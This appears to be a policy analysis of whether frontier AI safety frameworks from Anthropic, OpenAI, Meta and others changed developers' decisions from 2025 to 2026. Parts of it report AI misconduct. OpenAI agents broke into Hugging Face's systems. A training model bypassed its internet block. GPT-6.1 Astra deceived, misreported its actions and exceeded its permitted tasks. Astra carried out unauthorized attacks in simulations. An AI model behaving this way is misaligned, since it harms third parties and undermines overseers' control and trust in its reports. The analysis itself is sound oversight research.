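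| Summer 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident | Two weeks of training | Other grounds |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI halts Astra work that lacks stricter security | Astra might be Critical for cyber | Slower research | Required |
| August 2026 | OpenAI holds back its largest training run until 28 August | The incident and the Critical level | Later versions of Astra delayed | Consistent |
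| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and limits its cyber abilities | Astra met the threshold | Blocked features and false alarms | Required |
| September 2026 | OpenAI stops training its most capable models | An agent got around a block on internet access | Halted research | Other grounds |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | It overstepped its instructions and misreported its actions | No October launch | Consistent |

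Only two of the nine decisions were required, and both concern Astra. OpenAI made seven of the nine, six of them within about three months, so the nine decisions aren't independent pieces of evidence.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, on 7 April 2026. In tests, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. Defenders want the same ability to repair flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic therefore offered the model to organizations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only, and did not release it to the public.

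Anthropic tested a model, found a dangerous capability and restricted access, but it wrote in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Without that footnote, an outsider would naturally credit the RSP, because this is how a safety framework should work.

The RSP does not appear to have required the restriction. GovAI reports that Anthropic removed the policy's references to cyber operations, without explanation, in version 3.0, which took effect six weeks before the announcement. The removal probably made little difference here, because earlier versions had listed cyber operations only as a capability under "active assessment", not as a formal category like biological weapons. For the dangers the RSP did cover, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. It thought the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons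 would stay low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone.

The footnote is more credible than most of what companies write about their own frameworks, because Anthropic usually gains by crediting the RSP with its safety work and here it passed up an easy chance to do so. Anthropic did have one reason to call the decision voluntary, since a voluntary restriction does not oblige it to restrict the next model with similar skills. Only five days earlier, it had clarified in version 3.1 of the RSP that it remains free to take extra precautions, though it attributed that change to questions from readers.

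A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* says a pessimist would conclude from the footnote that the RSP had failed to restrict a dangerous model. The commenter suggests instead that Mythos Preview posed a specific threat, different from the general dangers of overly powerful AI that the RSP is meant to address. On either reading, Anthropic's restraint did not come from a rule in the RSP.

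Anthropic may have limited the release of Mythos Preview partly out of self-interest. Almost all of its business customers run an operating system and a web browser, so cyberattacks threaten them more directly than pathogens do. If criminals had used the model to attack those customers, Anthropic could have faced lawsuits and lost sales. The law may also have influenced the decision. Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which it wrote for regulators, defines catastrophic risk broadly enough to include an incident that causes $1 billion of damage, as a large cyberattack could. However, Anthropic cited the model's capabilities, not a legal duty, as its reason.

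The RSP did not require Anthropic to keep Mythos Preview from the public, but it may have indirectly shortened the restriction. Anthropic monitored the model for cyber misuse with probes similar to those in its Constitutional Classifiers, which its researchers had developed as part of their RSP commitments. It did not use the probes to block requests, so that trusted defenders could work freely, but it planned to block dangerous requests in models for the general public. In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while a small number of trusted partners can use Claude Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted. If the RSP had not pushed Anthropic to develop good filters, the company might have had to keep models of this kind from the public for longer.

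The RSP did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how Mythos Preview changed the analysis in its latest Risk Report, because the model was significantly more capable than those in the report. The system card contains such a discussion, but the critical post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company did not publish it when the policy said it should. If that is right, Anthropic was late with the one thing its framework required, while accepting a much more expensive restriction that the framework did not mention.

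### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a threshold for cyber, unlike the RSP. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, and it paused any internal work on the model if that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited access to networks and tools. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached this level. In one test, the model built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

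A model at the Critical level needs stronger safeguards during development and before release, so both decisions belong in the "required" class. OpenAI cited the framework as its reason for the August halt, and three weeks later the requirement clearly applied. A strict reader might still class that halt as "consistent", because OpenAI had not yet rated Astra as Critical at the time.

OpenAI also acknowledged that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections. Of the nine cases, this is the best evidence that a framework delayed a release. The delay was probably short. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, so if the finding of 7 August started the delay, it lasted at most 27 days. Outsiders can't be more precise without knowing OpenAI's original launch date. Sam Altman attributed the delay to needing "some extra time" to meet safety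 and alignment standards, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*.

The release also came with restrictions. The public version of Astra can review code and repair flaws, but refuses to write a working demonstration of an attack. OpenAI initially limited access for advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI's willingness to accept these interruptions suggests that sales were not its only concern.

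OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model. These figures measure the models' own refusals, before any separate filters are applied. We can't credit the whole improvement to the August decision, because OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with every launch since February.

A rough comparison of Mythos Preview and Astra suggests that a framework threshold was not the main source of restraint. Both models could find and exploit unknown flaws with little human help, and only OpenAI's framework had a threshold for that ability. Yet Anthropic kept all of Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI withheld only the most dangerous uses of Astra. OpenAI released the rest in stages, with paying ChatGPT users due to get access within days of the first organizations, according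 to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

The comparison is imperfect because Astra came out five months later. By then developers had better filters, defenders had had time to fix some flaws, and Anthropic had moved to a similar arrangement with Fable 5. Even so, the capability seems to explain the restrictions on customers better than the wording of either framework does. OpenAI's threshold probably mattered more inside the company, where it determined which work on Astra had to stop.

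### Pauses that followed incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. Astra was not involved. In response, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy.

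A company whose agents have just broken into another company has an obvious reason to stop and repair its security, whatever thresholds its framework sets. OpenAI's framework also did not clearly require these pauses, because the company had not rated any model Critical before September. The incident therefore exposed a danger that the thresholds had not captured.

The incident and the evidence about Astra are hard to separate as causes of OpenAI's actions in August, because OpenAI cited both. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that together they had made its work on safeguards more urgent. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, well after the two-week pause had ended. It was raising the safety and security standards for such runs at the time, which either cause would explain.

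One change, though, seems to have resulted from the threshold. OpenAI's new monitoring rules covered reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, after determining that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The date and the limitation to Astra both suggest that the cyber finding prompted this extension. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs.

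It is still unclear what OpenAI would have done with the same test results and no framework. Its agents had just broken into another business, so the prospect of a model even better at hacking might have led it to tighten security even without a policy that used the word "Critical". The framework may have contributed by making the response quick and automatic. But OpenAI wrote in August that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework, so some of its precautions were probably stricter than the framework required.

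The September pause was solely a response to an incident. On 20 September, an internal research model in training bypassed the block on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluations and tool use with its most capable models until it had taken further precautions.

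Under the procedure OpenAI had described in August, staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. If this alert was top-priority, staff took much longer than the procedure allowed. But the company then halted far more work than the single run that had caused the problem.

Lawsuits and incidents can change what a developer does only after something has gone wrong. A threshold has the advantage that it can work in advance, as when OpenAI restricted Astra before anyone had reported serious harm from it. In the summer of 2026, however, the incident came first, and OpenAI already had strong reasons to be careful when it applied its Critical level.

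### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. On 28 September it disclosed that it had shelved the release. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) writes that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

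Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Jain said OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but that a more persistent agent may also be more willing to take unsafe or unauthorized actions to finish them.

This was the only one of the nine decisions that cancelled a planned release, and Jain's published explanation does not mention a rule in the Preparedness Framework. The framework could have supported the decision. For a model as capable as Astra, OpenAI requires protection against both misuse by criminals and unauthorized actions by the model itself, and GPT-6.1's faults were of the second kind. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel, since few businesses would pay for an agent that exceeds its permissions and gives a false account of what it did. The company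 was also under scrutiny after two incidents in which its agents had got past their restrictions.

The timing makes it less likely that the safety explanation was an excuse. OpenAI disclosed the decision the day before its developer conference, where it has often presented new products and would have preferred to show a new model. The timing doesn't indicate whether the decision came from the framework or from other reasons for caution, since acting on any of them would have been inconvenient that week.

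It is also unclear how strict OpenAI's standard for release was. OpenAI called the original GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, meaning the most likely to act as its developers intended. It reported that Astra never attacked forbidden targets in tests where GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time. But according to Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in the institute's simulations. OpenAI released the original Astra and withheld its successor. If the framework had included a numerical limit, published in advance, it would have been easier to check whether the company applied the same standard to both.

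### An open-weight model and a personal assistant

On 11 July 2025, Altman announced on X that OpenAI would postpone the imminent release of an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run. He said the company would first run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, because it could not take the weights back once they were public. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August.

OpenAI reported at launch that it had tried to train gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and that even the altered model had not reached the High level set by its Preparedness Framework. But Altman's announcement of the delay did not cite the framework, and its description of the safety tests as "additional" suggests that the company was doing more than it had to. He had also delayed the launch in June because his researchers had made an unexpected advance. If launches slip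 by weeks for reasons like that, a three-week delay for safety tests shows fairly modest restraint.

Meta's delay lasted longer and had less to do with frameworks. Meta delayed Muse, a personal agent that can send emails, book travel and make purchases for its user, but not Muse Spark, the model it runs on. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent* reports that Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, said the company had delayed the release in April to make Muse more secure. Shah said the extra work allowed Muse to "cross the threshold", by which he meant minimum requirements for safety, privacy, performance and other qualities of the product, not a capability threshold.

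Muse's safeguards also fit this explanation. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta describes a second agent that checks everything Muse sends to the internet, and a store that lets Muse use passwords without seeing them. Muse also asks for permission before it sends an email or buys something. These measures protect users from an assistant that makes mistakes with their money and private data. Such mistakes are serious, but they are not on the scale of the dangers that frameworks address.

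Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, and that developers face legal liability if their models cause harm. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he cited the Muse delay as an example of a company acting responsibly. His explanation supported his argument that developers already had good reasons to be careful and could set their own pace, but it also matches what Meta built. Meta had adopted a safety framework and delayed a product for months, but concerns about customers and liability explain the delay better than the framework does.

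### Delays that nobody announces

Developers rarely announce launch dates far in advance, so outsiders usually can't tell when a launch has been delayed. The July 2025 delay became visible because OpenAI had already promised an open-weight model. Shah and Zuckerberg discussed the Muse delay in September, when Meta had a finished product to promote and could present the delay as evidence of its security.

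A framework could therefore have caused many delays that are missing from the table. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March, spends three weeks on an extra biology test that its framework requires, and launches in May. Nobody outside the company would know that it could have launched in April. Outsiders also wouldn't know about a model that managers cancelled before announcing it.

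When a company announces a delay, the reasons it gives may be misleading. "We need more time for safety" sounds better than "the model is unreliable" or "we do not have enough computing power". A delay can have all three causes, and the company may mention only the most respectable one. Such explanations would lead outsiders to overestimate the frameworks' effect, although missing cases would bias their estimate in the other direction.

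A framework can also change a developer's behavior without delaying a release. Suppose two developers each need ten weeks to build a safeguard before a launch planned for week 20. One starts in week 10 because it expects its model to reach a threshold, and it launches on time. The other waits for its test results in week 18 before starting, and it launches in week 28. The framework appears to have delayed only the second developer, although both built the same safeguard and the first planned better.

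Anthropic prepared ASL-3 safeguards before it had finished testing Opus 4. If other developers do the same, visible delays could become rarer even as the frameworks influence their work more.

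## What happened when following a framework became costly?

OpenAI's framework probably delayed Astra by less than four weeks, and Anthropic's biology filter used some computing power and annoyed some customers. A careful company might have accepted drawbacks like these without a written rule. Cases in which following a rule would seriously hurt the developer's commercial interests are more informative.

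Suppose a framework covers ten decisions in a year. In nine of them, following the rule is easy and removes one unit of risk each time. In the tenth, following it would delay the company's best model by six months and remove 41 units. If the developer follows the rule nine times and rewrites it before the tenth decision, it can truthfully claim perfect compliance, but the framework has removed at most 9 of the 50 units. If the developer would have taken the nine easy steps anyway, the framework has removed none. In real cases too, the rules that are hardest to follow probably remove the most risk, because a very capable model is worth more to both customers and criminals.

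A developer can rewrite a burdensome rule in good faith, though. A company that writes rules in 2023 for the models of 2026 will get some of them wrong, and a rule may turn out to be a heavy burden that provides very little protection. To judge a change, it helps to know how close the rule was to taking effect when the developer changed it, and what the developer did instead.

### From six months to a few days

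On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and described less thorough tests with fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One tester called the change "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the new model as o3 and reports that the sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

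Similar complaints had surfaced a year earlier, in July 2024, when the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to finish testing GPT-4o in about a week, in time for a May launch. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful. It had published its Preparedness Framework only five months before the launch.

In its reply to the 2025 report, OpenAI said automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who then led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A spokesperson later referred a journalist to the newly updated Preparedness Framework. Referring to the framework doesn't answer the complaint, since a developer can run every test on a list and still rush them.

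The contrast between six months and a few days may exaggerate the decline, because OpenAI spent the six months before GPT-4's launch on many kinds of safety work, not only tests. A former employee also criticized OpenAI for testing "checkpoints", unfinished versions of a model, instead of the version it released. OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. The practice was not new, since ARC never had access to the final version of GPT-4 either.

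OpenAI's automation explains the time saved on some tests better than on others. A computer can run thousands of multiple-choice questions overnight, but it can't do much to speed up a trial in which volunteers spend two days planning how to obtain a pathogen. Automation also doesn't help an outside expert given a week to find unfamiliar dangers.

Smaller steps between models could also justify shorter tests. If a new model is only slightly better than one OpenAI has examined for months, most of the old results still apply. This argument is weaker near a threshold, because even a small improvement can cross it. OpenAI already considered deep research close to one.

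The best evidence of neglect is the absence of some fine-tuning tests, because automation can explain why a test takes less time but not why it is missing. OpenAI had committed to checking whether someone could make its models more dangerous by fine-tuning them, for example on biological data. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini gave a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for newer models.

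However, OpenAI applied its monitor for biological and chemical risks to o3 even though the model was not rated High. A company has less need for a precise test if it plans to apply the safeguard whatever the result. OpenAI also ran demanding fine-tuning tests that summer on gpt-oss, whose weights anyone would be able to modify. This suggests that OpenAI cut back where it thought the risk was manageable, rather than losing interest in the risk. Competition still seems the most likely reason for the hurry, and the framework did not prevent it, though it may have ensured that the tests took place at all.

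In 2026, some tests took longer than a few days. OpenAI took 25 days to decide whether Astra was Critical, and METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring systems lasted three weeks. Neither period is comparable with the six months of safety work on GPT-4, because each covers only part of such work.

### Rules that changed as they came due

Anthropic faced the same conflict between speed and thoroughness, and changed its rule. Its first RSP required evaluations every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. It said that the delay had allowed better testing and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work. It also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several attempts.

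Anthropic missed its three-month testing deadline by three days, which is a trivial breach. It then lengthened the interval between scheduled tests to six months. That may well be a better interval, but Anthropic could have kept the three-month rule and hired more testers.

In May 2025, Anthropic changed a standard much closer to when it would apply. On 14 May, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard already did not require protection against theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 of the RSP extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic called the revision minor.

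Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that it was. As he read the new wording, Anthropic no longer had to protect its weights against employees with access to "systems that process model weights". Those employees might make up a large share of the technical staff. The change would matter even if they were all honest, because criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account.

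Anthropic argued that theft contributes little to the risk that amateurs will use Claude to make weapons. Greenblatt replied that thieves might take a valuable model for other reasons, and that it could then spread widely. He suspected that Anthropic had changed the old standard because it had failed to meet it. He acknowledged that there could be innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep up. He did not think that weaker security for Opus 4 was a very serious danger in itself.

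Karnofsky's later account makes the suspicion more plausible but does not confirm it. He considered protection against technically skilled employees unrealistic in the time available, and staff had disagreed about whether ASL-3 required it. If the old wording did require it, then without the new footnote Anthropic would have had to use temporary restrictions, delay Opus 4 or break its own rule.

Anthropic did keep the rest of ASL-3, including the biology filter, although it had an argument for dropping it. Since October 2024, a clause in the RSP had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent protection and thereby posed a serious risk to the world. Greenblatt thought that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to have crossed the threshold, and had much weaker safeguards. If he was right, Anthropic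 could have tried to use the clause, but it would then have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. The filter is still a fairly good example of a developer keeping to a rule despite some disadvantage to itself.

Critics also accused Anthropic of breaking an older promise. In 2023 it had committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the current RSP did not define ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. An Anthropic employee responded online that the report was false, pointing out that the RSP specified two ASL-4 thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against both before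 releasing it.

The employee was right about the thresholds. The CBRN-4 threshold, which concerns help to the weapons programs of states with moderate resources, dated from March 2025. But a threshold only identifies which models need ASL-4 protections, and GovAI notes that Anthropic never clearly defined those protections. Obsolete also pointed out that Anthropic had originally promised detailed "warning sign evaluations", which the later policy lacked. Obsolete corrected its article to say that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up PDF on its website.

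Anthropic had replaced the 2023 promise seven months before Opus 4, so the change looks less like a last-minute attempt to avoid a commitment than the security footnote does. Still, keeping the promise might have been useful, because Anthropic would have had to write down the next set of protections in 2025 and would have discovered sooner how hard they were to build.

### Dropping the promise to pause

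On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the RSP and removed the language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old policy required Anthropic to halt training if a model reached a threshold, unless the company could be certain that the model was safe.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave TIME two reasons, quoted by Futurism: stopping would not "actually help anyone", and unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic said it had hoped that, by the time models became this capable, governments would see the danger and help coordinate safeguards that a company could not easily achieve alone.

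According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach levels at which the old policy implied a need for protection against state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He also expected a long period in which Anthropic could neither show that its models were safe nor convince others that they were dangerous. He thought a company that stopped during that period would look alarmist and lose funding and staff to its rivals.

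He added that the prospect of a pause put pressure on Anthropic's judgments about whether a model had reached a threshold, but he did not think those judgments had been unreasonable.

Karnofsky also wrote that he did not believe any leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. He knew the company's deliberations, so his view is evidence about whether the promise would have changed what Anthropic did, although he had a reason to play down the value of a promise he was removing. GovAI had also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. If both are right, the promise would not have stopped Anthropic in the one situation it was written for.

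Even so, the promise may have influenced the company while people believed in it. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. Staff who expected that missing a standard would stop the next model had a strong reason to meet it. The belief also made Anthropic look more trustworthy to outsiders than its policy justified, and GovAI faults the company for not correcting that impression.

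Anthropic had always left itself some way out because of competitors, and GovAI traces how it widened.

| Version | When rivals' conduct allowed Anthropic to have weaker safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | When a rival reached or was about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
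| 3.0, February 2026 | By default, for the most demanding safeguards, unless rivals adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead |

Under the first two versions, Anthropic needed a reason to relax strict default safeguards, but under version 3.0 it needs a reason to go beyond the safeguards it already has. Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, told TIME that Anthropic seemed to be moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities (reported in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026)).

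Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic might soon have reached. A model would cross this threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but that this was becoming harder to say with confidence. Two weeks later, it replaced AI R&D-4 with a much higher threshold, at which AI would compress two years of progress into one.

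On the same day that it described this difficulty, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered at least some of what an affirmative case would have covered. The company therefore gave up an obligation that it was already partly meeting in another form. The timing still looks bad, but dropping the threshold and publishing nothing would have been more worrying.

GovAI's analysts, Williams and Freund, at first reacted badly to version 3.0 but later viewed it more favorably. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. But they prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They also value two additions, the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. The goals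 are not binding, and Anthropic judges its own progress.

Anthropic announced on 2 April that it had launched ambitious research projects and completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve safeguards, which met two of the Roadmap's goals. Launching a project is much easier than making it succeed, so these early achievements provide little evidence about whether the Roadmap will push Anthropic as hard as ASL-3 did.

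Developers have so far given up fairly little to follow their frameworks. When Anthropic foresaw a pause that might last years, it changed its policy instead. The old policy still had some value, because Karnofsky began arguing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year to get it through, and the policy could affect the company's plans in the meantime. But the change suggests a limit to how much a voluntary framework can make a developer give up.

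### What twelve revisions changed

Developers other than Anthropic also loosened their commitments. Zhu, whose dataset has 710 entries, traced twelve revisions by seven of the adopters. Three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Material changes included those that altered what a commitment covered, how strongly it bound the developer, or what had to happen after a given test result.

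The table gives figures for seven of the revisions. "Not fully announced" means that a reader could not tell from the developer's own account that the particular commitment had changed in that direction.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not fully announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
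| OpenAI beta to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account published |

Some of the changes concern the rules that would burden a developer most. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It listed this change in its changelog but left out a footnote under which models derived from one below High, for example by fine-tuning, would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubled rate of progress from its threshold for AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards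 and published no explanation.

Across the eight revisions for which developers published an account, 64% of material changes were not fully announced. For 34% of changes, the developer mentioned the general type of commitment but not what had happened to the particular one, and for another 30% it gave no usable indication. The share not fully announced was 70% for weakenings and 52% for strengthenings. Zhu does not infer that developers meant to hide anything, since the people who write a changelog may be most interested in what they have added.

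The 75% figure also leaves out 173 new commitments. If we count those as improvements, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Neither figure accounts for how important each change was. The loss of the pause commitment could matter more than dozens of additions, or less than one of them if nobody would have honored it. The study also didn't measure how burdensome each commitment was, so it can't establish that developers weakened rules because they had become burdensome.

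A Claude model first classified the changes, and Zhu then settled the uncertain and disputed cases himself. He checked the results with further runs of Claude models, but no second person coded the data independently. The models' classifications closely matched his on which changes were material and whether they strengthened or weakened the text. They matched less well on whether a developer had announced a change, and on a sample of difficult cases agreement fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The finding that changes tended to weaken the text is therefore more reliable than the exact share of changes that were unannounced.

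### Weaker text, same safeguards?

A developer can weaken its framework without changing what it does. GovAI points out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards when it adopted version 3.0 of its RSP, and made ASL-3 protection against chemical and biological weapons an explicit unilateral commitment. Anthropic gave up promises about protections it had not yet built. Six weeks later, it withheld Mythos Preview from the public although the RSP did not require it to.

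Some commitments also disappear from a framework because the developer has moved them elsewhere. In version 3.0, Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits to a separate document that it maintains to comply with the law. Zhu groups such moves with weakenings because readers can no longer find the commitment in the framework. However, a commitment could bind the company more tightly in a legal compliance document than it did in the framework.

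Weakening a framework's text could still affect later decisions. Suppose Anthropic trains a model that can substantially help a state's weapons program, and cannot protect the weights from other states. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would have had to pause, invoke the escape clause or visibly break the policy. Under version 3.0, it can explain in a Risk Report why it is going ahead. GovAI expects such a report would provoke less public scrutiny than a broken promise, even if Anthropic admitted in it that the risk was unacceptably high.

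## Were capability thresholds placed where developers already planned to act?

Developers choose both where to put a capability threshold and what they will do when a model reaches it. A developer could therefore put each threshold at the point where it would have added safeguards anyway. It would then keep every promise, and each activation of safeguards would look like a success, even though the framework had changed nothing. This possibility gives critics a reason to doubt much of the evidence that frameworks affect what developers do.

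Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at hacking, although the RSP had no threshold for hacking. If Anthropic had written one a year earlier and happened to set it at that model's level, outsiders would have credited the RSP for the restriction, even though Anthropic would have restricted the model anyway.

### When does a threshold matter?

Suppose a single number measures how dangerous a developer's best model is, and the number rises by 5 points a month. P is the level at which the developer would add a safeguard if it had no framework. T is the level at which its framework requires the safeguard. A developer that keeps its promises acts at whichever level comes first, so the framework brings the safeguard forward by

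max(0, P − T) points.

The rule binds only if T is lower than P. Here is what happens if P is 60:

| T | Developer acts at | Time gained | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 2 months | Safeguard added at the threshold |
| 60 | 60 | None | Safeguard added at the threshold |
| 70 | 60 | None | Safeguard added before the threshold |

Outsiders can't distinguish the threshold at 50 from the one at 60. The developer looks most careful with the threshold at 70, because it acts before it has to.

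A threshold set where a developer already planned to act can still have an effect if the developer has to prove that its model is safely below it. For example, if the developer must act unless it can show that its model scores at least 10 points below a threshold of 60, it has to act once the score passes 50, and the safeguard arrives two months earlier than planned. The RSP's burden of proof worked this way for ASL-3.

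A developer's plans can also change after it sets a threshold. In 2023 it might plan to act at 60 and set its threshold there, but by 2025, with rivals close behind, it might prefer to wait until 75. The old threshold would then bring the safeguard forward by three months, even though it matched the developer's plans when it was set. The threshold has this effect only if the developer doesn't revise it.

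Anthropic changed one of its capability thresholds in October 2024. Its first RSP required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. The revised policy made this threshold a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more tests and faster preparation, but not automatically to stricter safeguards. Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and that it no longer thought such abilities called for ASL-3. The threshold was lower than the point where Anthropic planned to act, so Anthropic removed the automatic requirement. It may have been right about the danger, but a rule can't bind a company that changes it after deciding it is too strict.

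### Biology and hacking

To find P, an outsider would need a plan that the developer made independently of its framework. The closest public document for biology is Anthropic's October 2024 description of its future ASL-3 safeguards, published seven months before it activated them. It already described most of the protections that Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4, such as real-time classifiers and a requirement that a colleague approve access to model weights.

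The plan does not show P, because Anthropic wrote it a year after the first RSP and presented it as a way to meet the RSP's requirements. Anthropic had defined ASL-3 in some detail in 2023, which makes it less likely that it designed the level around a filter it already had. But it introduced its system of capability thresholds on the same day as the plan, when its teams were already building the safeguards, so it could have adjusted the thresholds' wording to suit those safeguards.

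OpenAI's High level for biology and Anthropic's threshold both concern help to novices. That similarity suggests the two companies shared a view of the danger, rather than each setting a threshold where it already planned to act, although one may have copied the other. OpenAI's early monitor on o3 and o4-mini matches the last row of the table, unless OpenAI added it to prepare for the threshold.

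The objection is weaker for OpenAI's Critical level for cyber, which was in its framework by April 2025, sixteen months before OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached it. A company is unlikely to have a detailed plan that far ahead for a model that can break into well-defended systems on its own. Google DeepMind sets alerts below its thresholds for cyber and CBRN weapons. Like the 10-point margin in the example, these alerts can prompt action before P even if the threshold itself would not.

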